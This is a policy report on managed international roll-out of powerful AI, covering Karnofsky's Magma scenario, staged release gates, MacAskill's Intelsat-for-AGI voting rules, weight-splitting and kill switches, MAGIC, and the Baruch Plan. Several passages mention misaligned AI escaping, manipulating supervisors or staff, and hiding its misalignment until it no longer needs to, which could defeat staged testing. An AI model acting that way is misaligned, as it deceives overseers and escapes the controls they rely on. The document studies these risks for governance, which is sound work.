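# Managed international roll-out of powerful AI: staged release, testing at each stage and an international governing body

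## What a managed international roll-out is

In a managed international roll-out, the developer of a very powerful AI system (the company or state project that trained it) gives some or all of its control over the system's release to an international organisation. The organisation opens the system to a small group of users, watches what happens, tests the system again, and admits more users only if the results are good enough. At present, developers mostly make these decisions themselves, within the limits of domestic law.

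Calls for an international body to oversee advanced AI go back at least to 2023, when OpenAI's leaders were among those making them. In June 2026 Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could help slow the development of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability), according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. A worked example is the easiest way to see what such a body might do, and the best-known one predates both 2026 calls.

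### Magma and the IAIA

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a scenario about the period just before transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He assumed that such AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one. In the scenario, a company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year by training a model on human feedback across many kinds of task. Magma has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something comparable.

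Alongside Magma, the scenario includes an International AI Agency (IAIA), which Karnofsky named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. He left its legal form open, so it could be a private non-profit that monitors companies with their permission, or a treaty organisation that can shut projects down. For most of the scenario, its main asset is its reputation. It has attracted very good people, and governments follow its recommendations by default.

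Magma faces two risks. If it deploys its system, the system may pursue unintended goals and take control away from people. Karnofsky calls this action risk. If Magma holds back, someone less careful may deploy a similar system, which is inaction risk. Magma's lead gives it time to reduce action risk before inaction risk becomes acute.

Phase 1 lasts until some system is both transformative and reliably aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. Magma spends this phase mainly on alignment. It also guards the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with a copy can run and alter it. The same security has to keep a system that isn't yet aligned from escaping. Magma looks for deals with competitors, including mergers, that would ease some of the pressure to race, and publishes evidence that others can use, such as demonstrations of AI systems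 manipulating their supervisors. IAIA tries to know the state of every major project and to push careless developers into better practice, using measures that range from endorsements that help a company recruit to penalties or closure. Both Magma and IAIA share more with cautious developers than with reckless ones, because knowledge of how to make AI safe overlaps with knowledge of how to make it powerful.

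In phase 2, Magma has a powerful system it can trust, but others around the world might still deploy an untrustworthy one. Releasing Magma's systems now improves safety, because they find and patch security holes, look for signs of misaligned AI at work, and help to align their successors. IAIA can base a standard on Magma's methods, requiring a system of a given capability to do at least as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best known techniques. Magma and IAIA can also press states to accept monitoring by offering the most useful products only to those that do.

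Karnofsky acknowledged that this might not work. Techniques that align one generation of systems may fail on the next. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even if most systems are safe. Or careless developers may put in more resources and pull ahead. For these cases he described "drastic measures", in which IAIA would recommend, or order if it had the authority, that governments suppress dangerous AI development everywhere by any means necessary, including cyberattack and a credible threat of military intervention. As a last resort, he allowed that Magma and IAIA might support deploying a system with a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned, if the alternative was letting others deploy something worse. He wanted a high bar for that decision, because whoever makes it will be inclined to think the world is better off if they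 go first.

Phase 3 begins when the risk of a world run by misaligned AI has fallen very low. The remaining dangers come from people, since governments or companies might use AI to seize power. IAIA might try to broker a settlement between them if its mandate allowed it.

All of this depends on Karnofsky's explicit assumption that Magma and IAIA are both good actors and see each other that way. If that is wrong, he wrote, Magma may keep its distance from the agency, and the agency may act against Magma. Magma also keeps its model throughout. IAIA monitors, advises and sometimes threatens, but Magma decides when to deploy unless the agency has legal power over it. Someone who found Karnofsky's assumption too generous might design a managed roll-out, which relies on a transfer of control rather than on goodwill. In 2022, Karnofsky thought it was too early to push for an actual regulator, but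 not too early to work out how one could monitor projects and to train people who might staff it.

Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland worked through the scenario in a reply, and each estimated the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Even on his favorable assumptions, Lifland put it at 25% and Siegmann at 56%. Each was 90% confident that, after a few months of full-time thought, their estimate would fall within a given range, 10–50% for Lifland and 42–78% for Siegmann. Lifland's figure is the sum of four routes to an AI with thoroughly good values: an unforeseen theoretical insight, at 10%, and three more specific lines of research, at 5% each. Siegmann gave a 10–60% chance that the system turns out aligned without months of special work. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on whether Magma has advanced AI assistants, which Siegmann thought 50% likely. Siegmann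 put the chance of rescue at 50–90% with them and 10% without. These are two people's guesses, and the gap between them reflects how little anyone knew. Lifland thought much of the variation came from how hard alignment is, which no institution can change.

Siegmann and Lifland also proposed an amendment to Magma's plan: firms could agree beforehand to deploy whichever system is most aligned, no matter who built it. They argued that alignment is partly luck, so the firm that invests most in safety will not always end up with the safest system. In their toy model, a system's degree of alignment falls at random within 0.5 either side of what its developer spent on alignment, and the value of the resulting future is the square of that degree. One firm spends 1 and its rival spends 0.75. Before any test, the rival's system has an expected value of about 0.65. The bigger spender then tests its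 own system, which halves the uncertainty about it, and should prefer the rival's system if the test puts its own alignment below roughly 0.8. On these invented numbers, Siegmann and Lifland put the chance of that at 30%. Few boards of directors seem likely to stand aside for a competitor unaided, which raises the question of who should decide on a release.

### What changes hands, and when

"Handing over control" can mean several different things, and proposals that sound alike often differ in which of them they intend. A developer has four things to give:

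- Ownership is the legal title to the system and to the income from it.
- Custody of the weights is actual possession of the model. It matters more than title in an emergency, because whoever holds a copy can run it.
- The release decision is the right to determine whether and when the system goes out, and to whom.
- Access for testing lets outsiders examine the system while the developer keeps everything else.

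A hand-over is the transfer of any of these from the developer to the governing body, the international organisation that would decide on releases. They can easily be transferred separately. For example, a company could keep the title and the profits but still need the governing body's permission to sell. The body could also hold a copy of the weights without controlling the copy on the company's servers. If the body has the release decision but not sole custody, it depends on the developer to obey, so it also needs verification, a way to check on the developer without relying on the developer's word.

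The roll-out consists of stages and gates. A stage is a period in which the system is open to a defined set of users and uses, under defined monitoring. In one stage, for example, a few hundred vetted security researchers might use the system for three months with every query logged. A gate is the decision between two stages to widen access, keep it the same or withdraw it, based on stated evidence. That evidence comes largely from evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold.

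*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar gate between stages of development, for a national project in the United States. Before each new stage, the project would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that continuing is acceptably safe. A board of technical experts would have binding authority over steps such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Any effective gate must likewise require those who want to proceed to make the case for doing so, and a refusal must be binding.

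The governing body can shut off a system that runs only on servers it controls, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and keep running copies. Publishing the weights is therefore a final stage that the body cannot reverse. Theft of the weights has the same effect without anyone having decided to release them.

### How much of this the published plans contain

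In its full form, a managed international roll-out has a developer that hands over at least custody and the release decision, an international body that receives them, and a series of stages separated by gates. Two published plans come close to this, each in a different way.

The "Intelsat for AGI" design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes the hand-over but does not lay out successive stages of access. A jointly owned organisation would own the models, the founding states would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and deployment would require a two-thirds vote.

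*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) comes closer to a staged plan. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and only then build slightly stronger ones, stopping whenever the proof failed. It would first release narrow scientific tools, after checking them; general-purpose systems would come later, if at all. These are mostly stages of building AI rather than releasing it. No other developer would hand systems over to the consortium, because member states would ban all advanced AI development outside it.

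Other plans include only single parts of a managed roll-out. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) described "release gate regulation", under which a national regulator authorises deployment based on independent tests and can otherwise demand more tests, safeguards or training. An international agency would harmonise and monitor the regulators' work, and a state without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would provide access for testing but not the other parts of a managed roll-out. Developers using more than a set amount of compute (specialised chips and the calculation done on them) would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. According to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test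 Frontier AI Models*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a US-led testing organisation that would be modelled on the self-regulatory body for American securities firms and might later become the foundation for international standards.

Two other plans are motivated by the same fears but reject a managed roll-out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop the training of more capable systems, so that there would be nothing dangerous to roll out. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would have many companies in many countries advance slowly, with all their AI research public, and no single body would control the technology. This report discusses both plans mainly for their criticisms of a managed roll-out.

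### The argument and its weak points

Advocates seldom set the case for the full form out in steps. Reconstructed from the plans above, it runs like this:

1. The harm that a very powerful AI system can do crosses borders.
2. Some of the system's faults appear only when people use it.
3. Its developer has an interest in releasing it.
4. One state's regulator cannot bind developers in other states, and those states have no good reason to trust it.
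5. Therefore an international body should hold the gates.

The claim that AI's risks cross borders is the least controversial. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of systems that can help design dangerous chemicals or write code for cyberattacks. People can buy AI products from abroad, and harm from accidents and misuse spreads between countries, so a state's own rules may fail to protect its population. Delay can also do harm across borders. If Magma's system could be patching security holes in every country's hospitals, a governing body that keeps it at an early stage for another six months leaves all of those hospitals exposed.

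Releasing a system in stages is justified because some faults appear only in use. If laboratory tests found everything, one check before release would be enough. This reasoning has decent support. Belfield observed that governments have often learned what a system can do only after its training, or even its deployment, and Hausenloy and colleagues noted that some capabilities came to light only once millions of people had the model. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2040*, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable, misaligned system might realise that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. Staged access reveals accidental mistakes, but it could be useless against deliberate concealment, or even harmful, because each stage passed without a visible fault would add to everyone's confidence.

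Systems that keep learning after release pose a related difficulty. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with an architecture that picks up new skills on the job. Safety cases in that scenario depend on studying a model before release, but a model that changes afterwards is no longer the one that was studied. A governing body could respond by testing continuously during each stage, but the test a system passed to enter that stage would still say little about the system as it is now.

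Developers have an interest in releasing their systems. Karnofsky feared that companies racing to sell impressive products would build systems that were safe enough to be commercial but still catastrophic. Siegmann and Lifland added that prestige, as well as money, would make it hard to hold back. A developer also has a great deal to lose from a disaster, and OpenAI's leaders have publicly asked for a body that could slow them down. This counts against the concern, though perhaps less than it seems to, because they asked for coordinated action, which would slow their competitors too. A company can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still have every reason not to do so alone.

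The step about national regulators faces the most serious rival proposal. A gate in one country delays release there, but it achieves little beyond the catch-up time, which is how long a developer outside the scheme takes to build an equally capable system. Ho and colleagues add that states may not want to regulate firmly because they see AI as a source of geopolitical advantage. Kokotajlo's answer in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox was that each country could regulate its own companies as long as every other country could verify what was going on. If he is right, rival countries need good inspection but not a common regulator. Belfield's chip rule also challenges this step, because a group of states that controls the supply of advanced chips can bind outsiders without admitting them to the group.

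Even if all four premises hold, they don't fully support the conclusion. They support giving an outside body access for testing and a binding say over release. They support giving it custody only if the developer, or the developer's government, would otherwise ignore a refusal. They don't support giving it ownership, which needs a separate argument about who should share in the profits and the power. Much of the disagreement between the published plans is about custody and ownership.

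*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that any international body modelled on the IAEA would rely on diplomacy, which moves much more slowly than AI develops, and that the industry might capture its overseers. Forethought lists bureaucracy and the concentration of power among the drawbacks of its own preferred design. These faults are serious, but people who design institutions have at least some experience in limiting them. Scher and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to design around. They hold that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI to human values. If no available test can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, the international body would have only the developer's hopes to rely on and could not honestly approve any release. A defender of staged release has to believe that the tests, though imperfect, are informative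 enough to be worth waiting for.

### Four questions for any such scheme

Experience with other technologies has some bearing on whether that belief is reasonable and whether states would ever accept the arrangement. Governments have tried to put nuclear materials under international control, laboratories have given up stocks of a deadly virus, and drug regulators have decades of practice with staged testing. These precedents differ from AI and from one another, so a comparison is useful only if it covers the same questions for each.

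Schemes described as international control can differ greatly in what is handed over. One might transfer ownership and custody, while another might only let inspectors in for a week.

What the tests can show depends on how large each stage is, how long it lasts and what kinds of fault could go unnoticed in it. It also matters whether anyone could still reverse the release afterwards.

Those who join a managed roll-out willingly are seldom the ones it was designed to restrain. If the governing body cannot make outsiders comply, it can manage the roll-out only until they catch up with its members.

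The governing body would need the trust of rival countries. Karnofsky could assume that Magma and IAIA thought well of each other, but the US and Chinese governments would each want to know who appoints the inspectors, who controls access to the AI systems, and what happens if the other side withdraws.

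## A jointly owned AI project: the Intelsat for AGI proposal

"Intelsat for AGI" is one of the most detailed published proposals for a shared AI project that rival governments could trust. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation, in January 2026, and also posted it to a forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill called the design a work in progress and expected many of its details to be wrong, but he made it concrete so that governments would have a starting point if an event suddenly changed what they were willing to do.

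### How the organisation would work

Nine states would found the organisation. Five of them (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share secret intelligence with one another. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other states and very large companies could buy shares later.

The organisation would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks it is worth it because a project that is far ahead of everyone else can stop at a dangerous moment without being overtaken, and even a few months' pause could be very valuable.

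To protect that lead, members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty attached to the design would, however, let a member train a model using more than 10^27 operations if the organisation approved and could check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research.

Non-member states that keep to the same limit and don't attack members would be "in good standing". They could use the organisation's models cheaply through its servers, without getting the weights. They could also trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits, and the organisation would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any other state would be shut out of AI-related trade. This all requires a way to verify how much compute a foreign country is using, and for what.

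### Who could decide what

Shareholders would vote in proportion to their shares. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The US could pass any of them alone, because everyone else together would have at most 48% of the vote.

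Major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights and choosing the values it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The US could block any of these decisions alone, but to pass one it would need five other founders and another 14.7 percentage points of votes. The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, only a third of a point above the threshold. If a non-US founder with an average holding (just under 2%) voted no, the rest would need votes from outside the group. Each founder counts equally toward the six, New Zealand as much as Germany, so any four could also block a major decision, however few shares they owned.

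These figures change if companies buy the shares that are for sale, because privately held shares have no votes and each remaining share then carries a larger fraction of the total vote. If private investors hold *c* percent of the equity, the US has 52/(100 − *c*) of the votes, which reaches two-thirds when *c* is 22.

| Equity in private hands | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
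|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 52.0% | 14.7 percentage points |
| 10 points | 57.8% | 8.9 percentage points |
| 22 points | 66.7% | none |
| 23 points | 67.5% | none |

If another country bought slightly more than one point, the US would fall back below two-thirds of the votes. But the table assumes that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, and it may not. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and gives non-members only a share of the profits. Without those votes, the US would reach two-thirds once private investors held 12 points. Unsold shares may not carry votes either. If they don't, the US starts out with 67.5%.

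Once the US has two-thirds of the votes, the only remaining check on it is the rule that a set number of founders must also agree. MacAskill included this rule in his main description, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Read literally, the treaty would let the US release a model's weights or amend the treaty by itself if there were enough private shareholders. This is probably an oversight in a plain-English sketch, but it removes the other founders' main protection.

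The draft's list of major decisions also has gaps. It includes when to deploy a model but not when to start training a larger one, though a supermajority would have to agree on a general policy for when to scale up. It is also unclear whether "deploy" covers using a model inside the project to speed up AI research. If internal use isn't covered, the US could approve it with its vote alone, even though it is the step most likely to produce the very rapid progress MacAskill worries about.

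The list also doesn't mention withdrawing a model after release. Whichever voting rule applied, the US could prevent a withdrawal, because the other shareholders can't reach even a simple majority without US votes. The allies would therefore have a real say in releasing a model, but could influence its withdrawal only through the physical controls.

### Keys and switches

The physical controls are meant to guard against the US breaking the agreement, for example by seizing the data centres once they contain AGI. The organisation would spread its data centres across the founding states, with half of the capacity in the US, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. Decrypting the divided model weights would require six of the nine founders.

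For the second control MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. Its simplest version needs two people. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person knows one point on the line. One point is useless alone, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Two points fix the line and give away the secret. To require six people instead of two, one replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to fix:

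f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here *s* is the secret number and the other coefficients are random. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six founders can together solve for *s*. In practice the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that five founders learn nothing about *s*. Because a large model's weights take up a lot of space, the organisation would probably encrypt them with an ordinary key and split only that key among the founders.

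This lock would require a minimum number of founders to agree even if the treaty did not. The model would also remain recoverable if three founders lost their shares of the key. But the lock protects the model only in storage. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the machines may be able to copy the weights, and half of the machines would be on American soil. Training also produces the weights in readable form, on computers that a contractor operates. MacAskill proposes the lock only "if technically feasible", a condition that would be hard to meet for a model in daily use.

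The kill switches would still work on a running model, so they are the stronger check and the one the US is least likely to accept. MacAskill concedes this and mentions a milder alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were cheating. But if the US owned half the chips, that half would keep running even if the other eight founders destroyed all of theirs.

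### Testing inside the project

The draft treaty defines a model as safe if it has undergone extensive tests to minimise the risk of losing control of it and cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan. It defines a model as secure if even a state cannot steal it and nobody can realistically alter it to make it unsafe. This security requirement seems to rule out publishing the weights of any powerful model, since anyone who has them can retrain it. MacAskill nevertheless includes releasing weights among the decisions members could make.

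MacAskill doesn't set out a series of tests, but an international project could adopt the safety-case checkpoints from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the plan for an American national project. There would be one before the main training run, one after it, one before any use of the model inside the project, and one each time the technical teams wanted to give the model access to more systems or data. A supermajority of the project's board would have to agree at each checkpoint. The second and third checkpoints come before anyone outside the project uses the model, which would close the gap left by the word "deploy" in MacAskill's list.

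The same scheme lets junior staff halt a training run at once if they suspect an imminent danger. They would do this through a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Keeping the run halted would take approval from increasingly senior people, and after some hours the decision would go to the board. Stopping a run is therefore easier than continuing it, whereas an ally would find it hard to withdraw a model under MacAskill's voting rules.

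The two designs conflict over the off switch. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends cutting the data centres off from outside networks to prevent theft. It notes that this makes remote shutdown impossible, so even the president would have to send the order through a person on site. Leaders in nine capitals therefore couldn't hold working kill switches. Each founder could post an officer at every site with the authority to cut the power, but the host state could arrest the officer.

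The two proposals also differ over who should judge. The American project's expert board would, as far as possible, rule only on technical safety. In Intelsat for AGI, governments would vote on deployment according to their shares, and they would presumably weigh profits and the military balance as well as test results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* acknowledges that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that long pauses are likely. Shareholders who had paid for the largest training run in history might find such pauses hard to accept.

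### What the real Intelsat did

At the start of the 1960s the US was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the US could have built a global network alone and chose a joint one for its own reasons, without real pressure from allies. American officials wanted influence in developing countries and a quick success that the world could see. They also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which they expected to serve mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a system. Two years later the US, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement, with COMSAT as manager.

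The text of that treaty, in the UK government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the US 61.0% of the votes. The UK had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the total, and everyone else's share would then shrink in proportion. At worst the US would fall to 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, so it could never lose its majority. (Forethought gives the starting figure as 60.1%, which must be a slip, since it would have let the US drop to 49.9%.)

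For fourteen kinds of decision, the US also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 points. If sixty days passed without agreement on certain matters, such as contracts and launches, 8.5 points became enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not veto them.

MacAskill's rules would give allies about the same weight as the 1964 rules did. In 1964 the US needed 12.5 of the 39 points of the vote that it didn't hold, or 32%. In Intelsat for AGI it would need 14.7 of 48, or 31%. But the older rule is better worded. It required a margin above the largest member's vote, so the US would have needed the same 12.5 points of outside support however large its own share became. A fixed two-thirds threshold stops constraining the US once it has two-thirds of the votes. If the new treaty used the 1964 formula,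 private shareholders could not eliminate the allies' say in the way the table above shows.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and had global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Members took most decisions unanimously. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

The US had obtained its favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. The interim agreement set a target of January 1970 for a permanent one, which took effect in February 1973. The permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, put the American stake at 19%. By then the organisation had 139 member countries.

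Competition ended the arrangement. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) describes how private satellite companies and fibre-optic cables began taking business from Intelsat in the 1980s. Competitors complained that Intelsat paid little tax and was immune from lawsuits, and its own decision-makers complained that an intergovernmental body couldn't react quickly enough to the market. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company.

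### Where the likeness fails

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes share ownership of a strategic technology it could have kept to itself, and that its allies will accept minority stakes. It is much weaker evidence that a jointly owned body can hold a product back. Intelsat's members all wanted the network running as soon as possible, so the organisation never had to make them wait. A faulty satellite also harmed mostly its owners, and nobody could copy one by stealing a file.

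Forethought names several other differences between AGI and communications satellites. AGI would matter far more to armed forces, so the US would be more reluctant to share it. The American government controlled every satellite launcher and had funded much of the early research, whereas private companies lead in AI and own most of the chips. But the US depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites, because Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are, for now, irreplaceable in making advanced chips. This gives the allies bargaining power, though it may also make negotiations longer.

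The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on renegotiation. MacAskill's treaty, like the 1964 agreement, is explicitly interim. It would expire five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever came first. In the 1960s, both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so a promise of better terms later was worth having, and the US kept that promise. After five years with AGI, however, the organisation may be much stronger than any state outside it, and the US, with 52% of the votes and half the computers, would have little need to give anything up. Forethought concedes that the US may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance increases.

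### MAGIC: a stricter monopoly

MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, would also be a monopoly, but one meant to allow slow development, since it would have no rivals to race, whereas MacAskill's organisation would train the largest models in the world to stay ahead.

The project's members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a set size. Later they would track advanced chips through a register and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that didn't comply. Research would take place in a neutral location, in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, with no internet connection. Staff would work in separate compartments. Their private lives would be monitored, and they could go to prison for leaks.

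Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on compute works only while compute remains a good measure of a model's capability. As methods improve, smaller runs will produce dangerous models, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit. They also acknowledge that a single facility would probably make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. Safety research could itself create danger, because a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller, better understood model might also make the largest existing models much more capable. They would therefore have MAGIC vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from its own member states.

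They also imagined the US and China championing MAGIC together, with membership open to every state. This makes MAGIC more legitimate than MacAskill's club of nine, but much harder to bring about. They explicitly set aside political feasibility, while MacAskill put it at the top of his list of requirements. Most of the seemingly unfair features of his design come from that choice.

### Too much power in one place

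A single project might become more powerful than the governments that created it, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from that possibility. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what its systems are trained to obey. If those systems then improve themselves very quickly, the project could soon be able to disarm every army or stop anyone else from building a rival, which would make its board an unelected world government.

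Forethought therefore concludes that it would be better for the board to represent several democracies than one company or one state, because the other members can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. It uses a rough calculation to argue that a coalition is good enough. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and going from there to all of humanity adds less than two. But the calculation assumes that every citizen of a member state has a real say. Under MacAskill's rules a German citizen would have very little, because one government would make the ordinary decisions and the other eight would in effect be observers.

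Forethought's researchers disagree about whether Western AGI projects should merge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging them would be bad because it would concentrate power, whereas separate companies can compete with and check one another. MacAskill has also become more doubtful since first writing his proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress driven by software alone will be modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If he is right about both, there is less need for a monopoly, but its dangers remain.

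The strongest reply is that if governments are going to take over AI development anyway, a project run by nine of them is safer than one run by a single government. But the other eight would need controls that work against the largest member, and MacAskill thinks the US might refuse the most important of these, the kill switches.

### Leaks and delays

More participants mean more people who can leak, and MacAskill lists this among the drawbacks of an international project. Dividing the key helps protect stored copies, because a thief would need parts of it from six governments instead of one, but it doesn't protect against an engineer with access to a running model. Forethought finds the effect of centralising unclear, because a single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but may also attract larger and earlier attacks. Forethought has suggested giving full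 technical access only to the founders, which could reduce the risk of leaks, though four of the nine are outside the intelligence-sharing arrangement that makes the other five comfortable with one another.

Intelsat's history partly supports the complaint that international bodies are slow. But GAO recorded such complaints when Intelsat had well over a hundred members and was losing customers to private rivals. A project with nine founders, one of which can take ordinary decisions alone, should move faster, and the ban on outside training is meant to remove the rivals. The gates between stages are also meant to cause some delay.

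What happens when members can't agree matters more. Under the sixty-day rule of 1964, delay made approval easier, which suited a race to launch satellites. The same rule for AI would permit a system's release despite an unresolved safety dispute. A managed roll-out needs the opposite default, keeping a system at its present stage until the members agree to move it.

Setting up the organisation could take longer than running it. The Intelsat negotiations, which Forethought regards as quick, took two years from the act of Congress to the signing. In a companion proposal, Forethought suggests that the US pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses certain thresholds, and invite other states to draft treaties during the pause. Two years' work would fit into that month only if somebody had already done most of it, which is a fair argument for writing detailed drafts now.

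### China outside and the US inside

MacAskill left China out of the founding group because he assumed the US would refuse to include it. China could join later as an ordinary shareholder, and he excluded Taiwan from the founders to make this more likely. But the terms are poor for China. Even if it bought all 23 points for sale and persuaded every country in good standing to vote with it, it would have 33% of the votes, a third of a point short of a veto over major decisions. It would have no share of the key to the weights and no kill switch. In return for giving up its own frontier models, it would get dividends, access and a promise that the organisation would respect its sovereignty, which it could not enforce once the organisation had superhuman AI.

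MacAskill replies that staying out would be worse, since a state that refuses the terms loses all AI-related trade. He also thinks that a project led by the United Nations would be less feasible and could stall in the Security Council. These points explain why the US and its allies might prefer his design, but they give China little reason to trust it. The Soviet Union lost little by staying out of Intelsat, because its long-distance communications were mostly domestic and it was well behind in the technology anyway. China has strong AI companies and good reason to want to keep them. If it refused to join, the organisation could be cautious only until China caught up.

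The US must also have a reason to join, and MacAskill gives several. Other countries would share the cost, which he thought could reach $1 trillion for a single training run by the end of the decade. Foreign researchers might be more willing to take part, and the US would have priority access to the best chips. He adds that if the US went ahead alone, allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or supply it to China, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or build a competitor, as European states did with Airbus when they feared an American monopoly in airliners. The threat over chips would be stronger if Taiwan were among the founders.

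How persuasive these arguments are depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, the main attraction is sharing the cost, and they might prefer to let private companies keep paying. If they expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly, they would accept much larger sacrifices and take extreme threats from allies more seriously. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more probable. Leaders who believed AGI would give them a decisive advantage might also be especially unwilling to share it.

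In 1964 the US led in satellite communications, and it shared the technology through Intelsat because it wanted other countries to use the network. It kept a majority of the votes. In 1946 it had offered, through the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy, a far more dangerous technology, under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

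## The Baruch Plan: handing over nuclear technology in stages

The American offer of 1946 is the closest precedent for a managed roll-out. The United States alone had nuclear weapons, knew that this would not last, and proposed to hand its nuclear materials, plants, knowledge and finally its weapons to an international body in stages. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) sets out the body's design. Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, their chairman. Three months later the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version of the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

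### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The consultants first tried to make inspection work, but gave up. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to judge the owner's intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people they were checking, and might not recognise a new kind of factory.

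The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority, set up under the United Nations, should own and run everything intrinsically dangerous. That meant uranium and thorium mines, refineries, enrichment plants, reactors that make plutonium, and all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including running small research reactors and making radioactive isotopes for medicine. They could also run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

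This monopoly was meant to make inspection manageable. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The bans on outside training in MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI follow the same logic, since detecting a banned training run is easier than telling whether a permitted one has a bad purpose.

The consultants acknowledged that the Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they were in. They wanted the plants and stockpiles spread among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. A government worried about American intentions could feel safer only once some of the dangerous plants were inside its own borders. By comparison, MacAskill's design would leave half of the computers in the US.

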